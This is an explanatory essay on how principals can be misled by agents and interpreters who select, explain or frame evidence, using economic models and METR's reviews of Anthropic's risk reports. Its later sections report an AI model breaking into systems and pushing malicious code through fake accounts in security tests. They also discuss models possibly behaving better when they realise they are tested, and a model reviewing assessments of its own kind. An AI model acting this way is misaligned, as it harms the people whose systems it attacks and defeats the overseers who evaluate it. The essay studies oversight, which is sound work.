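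Even when nobody is trying to mislead the principal, working out what a set of facts supports can take a lot of computation. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers an agent who has a list of facts and wants to report a selection that makes the principal sufficiently confident of some claim. With 20 facts, there are 1,048,576 possible selections. Wojtowicz concludes that finding a selection that works is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but most computer scientists believe no method can always find one quickly.

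His conclusion is right, but his proof contains a mistake. It relies on cases in which reporting every fact is always best, and those cases are easy to solve. Suppose instead that each fact rules out several scenarios in which the claim is false and one in which it is true. The agent then wants to rule out every scenario in which the claim is false, using as few facts as possible. This is a version of set cover, a problem long known to be NP-complete.

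An agent with more computing power than the principal can have an advantage even if both have the same facts. The agent may find ten facts that together make a company look safe, and the principal can confirm that they do. But the principal may be unable to find another ten that together make the company look dangerous.

This result concerns the worst case, but cherry-picking is often easy, as when a drug company reports only its most successful trials. The quick check also assumes that the principal can calculate how likely the claim is once the facts are selected. An investor who can't read a geological survey can't do that and needs someone to explain what it implies.

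### Interpreters who choose what to explain

An interpreter can mislead the principal by explaining only part of the evidence, even if every explanation is accurate. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) study this in *Strategic Interpretations*, where the principal cannot read the agent's message without help. The agent, or an interpreter on the agent's side, supplies true statistics about how some parts of the message relate to the facts.

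Suppose a company's report on a project has two sections, both written in jargon. If the project is good, the company makes both sections favourable. If the project is bad, it makes one favourable and the other unfavourable, choosing at random which is which. The interpreter explains only one section, always a favourable one, and truthfully tells the principal that this section is favourable for every good project and half of the bad ones.

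If 40 percent of projects are good, the principal is now 57 percent sure that this one is good and approves it. The same happens with every project, so the principal also approves all the bad ones. Anyone who could read both sections would have recognised a bad project immediately.

Longer reports make this easier. With four sections, the company can make two of them favourable for a bad project, and the interpreter can explain only those two. Each pair is favourable for all good projects but only one bad project in six, so the explanation is more convincing. The table gives the lowest share of good projects at which the agent can always win approval, if the principal approves any project that is at least as likely to be good as bad.

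| Sections in the report | Interpreter may explain several | Interpreter may explain only one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 14% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 9% |

The result depends on the principal never asking why the interpreter skipped the other sections. In the two-section example, a principal who tossed a coin to choose which section the interpreter must explain would catch half of the bad projects.

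Honest interpreters help, but agents adapt to them. For a four-section report when 40 percent of projects are good, Eliaz and colleagues' formula gives an approval rate of 88 percent instead of 100 if half of the interpreters are honest and explain everything, and the agent doesn't know which kind the principal has. The approval rate would still be 80 percent if all interpreters were honest, because the model lets the agent commit in advance to a way of writing reports that leaves the principal just willing to approve.

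### Interpreters who supply the story

An interpreter can also mislead a principal who sees and understands every fact. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who cannot change the data but can propose a model, or story, that connects past data to a prediction. Principals choose the story that best fits the data.

For example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor, who started with no idea of the entrepreneur's chance of success, wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. If the chance has been the same throughout, the investor should put it at 57 percent. The entrepreneur argues that the early failures no longer count because something changed after the second company. If so, the investor should put the chance at 80 percent.

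Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume the first story is true, but the false one fits better. The exact sequence of two failures and three successes has a probability of 1.7 percent under the true story and 8.3 percent under the entrepreneur's. An investor who only compares these figures will believe the entrepreneur, even if an honest adviser has explained the true story.

The investor's mistake is to ignore that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. Suppose the investor had thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of such a change, equally likely after any of the first four companies. Taking all these possibilities into account, the investor would put the sixth company's chance of success at 61 percent. A principal can partly guard against this mistake by asking interpreters to say, before they see the data, how they will read it.

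Competition between interpreters does not necessarily lead the principal to the truth. Each tries to offer the story that best fits the data, but a story that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, which gives the principal little reason to change their mind. Competition therefore tends to leave the principal close to what they already believed. Even an honest interpreter may do better with a false story that fits past data too closely but leads to the right conclusion, because a rival could easily find a story that fits better than the true one.

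Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that principals cannot invent their own stories and do not discount stories from biased sources. They find much the same results if principals require stories from more biased persuaders to fit the data better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, has interpreted Anthropic's risk reports. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards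 would probably prevent several kinds of harm.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

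A principal who reads only the conclusion would miss why this disagreement matters. The table uses invented numbers for a company and a reviewer who agree on today's risk.

| | Model is badly misaligned | It could cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the company's estimate rises to 0.2 percent and the reviewer's to 10 percent. A principal deciding whether to allow that model needs to know each party's reasons, because their shared conclusion applies only to the current model.

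Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not examine the underlying records to check whether the report described them correctly or left something out. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any conclusions before publication.

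METR had much more access for its November review, which covered the risk of AI automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

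Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal omissions. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the set was discovered while the company was assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

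Even well-informed interpreters can disagree about what the same results imply. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in a set of security tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, so a principal cannot use the results to choose between them. Tests that the models cannot distinguish from real use would help.

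### Can AI systems judge research proposals?

An AI system could read far more proposals than any human reviewer, but the principal would first need to know how well it judges them. Suppose the principal tests a model on 100 pairs of proposals, and the model picks the proposal experts prefer in 60 of the pairs.

That would be weak evidence of skill if the principal had tried several models and kept the best. Someone tossing a coin would match the experts at least that often about 3 percent of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one did this well would be about one in four. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

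Without such a test, a principal might assume that systems that can prove famous conjectures can also judge research proposals. But the systems may have had much less feedback on proposals. A proof checker can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, but a research proposal may take years to succeed or fail.

Asking several copies of one model would add little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

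### When a second interpreter helps

The same problem arises with human experts. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an interpreter who is right 80 percent of the time approves it. The principal should now be 80 percent sure that it is sound. A second interpreter's approval may raise this confidence a lot or not at all.

| Second interpreter, who also approves | Principal's confidence |
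|---|---|
| Independent and right 80% of the time | 94% |
| The same, but repeats the first interpreter's verdict half the time | 86% |
| Always repeats the first interpreter's verdict | 80% |
| Approves everything | 80% |

Two interpreters can make the same mistake even if neither works for the other. Jurkovic and colleagues reached their own view of Anthropic's evidence, but an error in that evidence could have misled both them and Anthropic. If the interpreter is the agent's own model, it could find many oversights, but it might also miss a kind of misbehaviour that it does not recognise as wrong. Anthropic has used Claude in this role. Its risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment of Claude models, and Claude also checked the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

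An interpreter's incentives also affect how a principal should read its verdict. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

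His concern weakens METR's reassurances more than its criticisms. Suppose a friendly reviewer approves 95 percent of sound reports and 70 percent of unsound ones. If half of all reports are sound, an approval raises the principal's confidence in a report only to 58 percent, but an objection lowers it to 14 percent. If METR does lean towards Anthropic, its criticism of the company's evidence deserves particular attention. In its review of the section on automated research in the earlier February report, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

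An AI agent with the opposite incentive, as in debate, would look for faults that a friendly reviewer might overlook. But the principal would still have to judge whether an alleged fault was real. A principal who cannot do this may rely on cues such as the interpreter's reputation, as jurors relied on an expert's credentials when his testimony was too technical.

One way to reduce this dependence is to let other experts examine the same evidence. Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra recommends that evaluators publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also show which evaluators are competent. Most principals could not interpret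 that evidence either, but they would no longer depend on a single interpreter, because anyone with the necessary skill could publicly point out a mistake.

A track record is the best evidence of an interpreter's skill, but for rare disasters it takes a very long time to build. The company discussed earlier puts the risk of a catastrophe in the coming year at 0.1 percent, while a critic might put it at 10 percent. If a principal thinks the two are equally likely to be right and the year passes without a catastrophe, the principal should then be only 53 percent confident in the company's estimate.

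The principal can learn faster whether a reviewer is reliable by testing them on fictional risk reports with planted errors. An investor could test an analyst the same way with loan portfolios, because rigging a portfolio is easy even when detecting the rigging is hard. An analyst who tossed a coin to classify each of ten rigged and ten honest portfolios, shown in random order, would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. If Arora and colleagues' assumption is correct, no analyst will reliably do better than guessing on large portfolios with well-hidden rigging, so the investor need not pay for the analysis.
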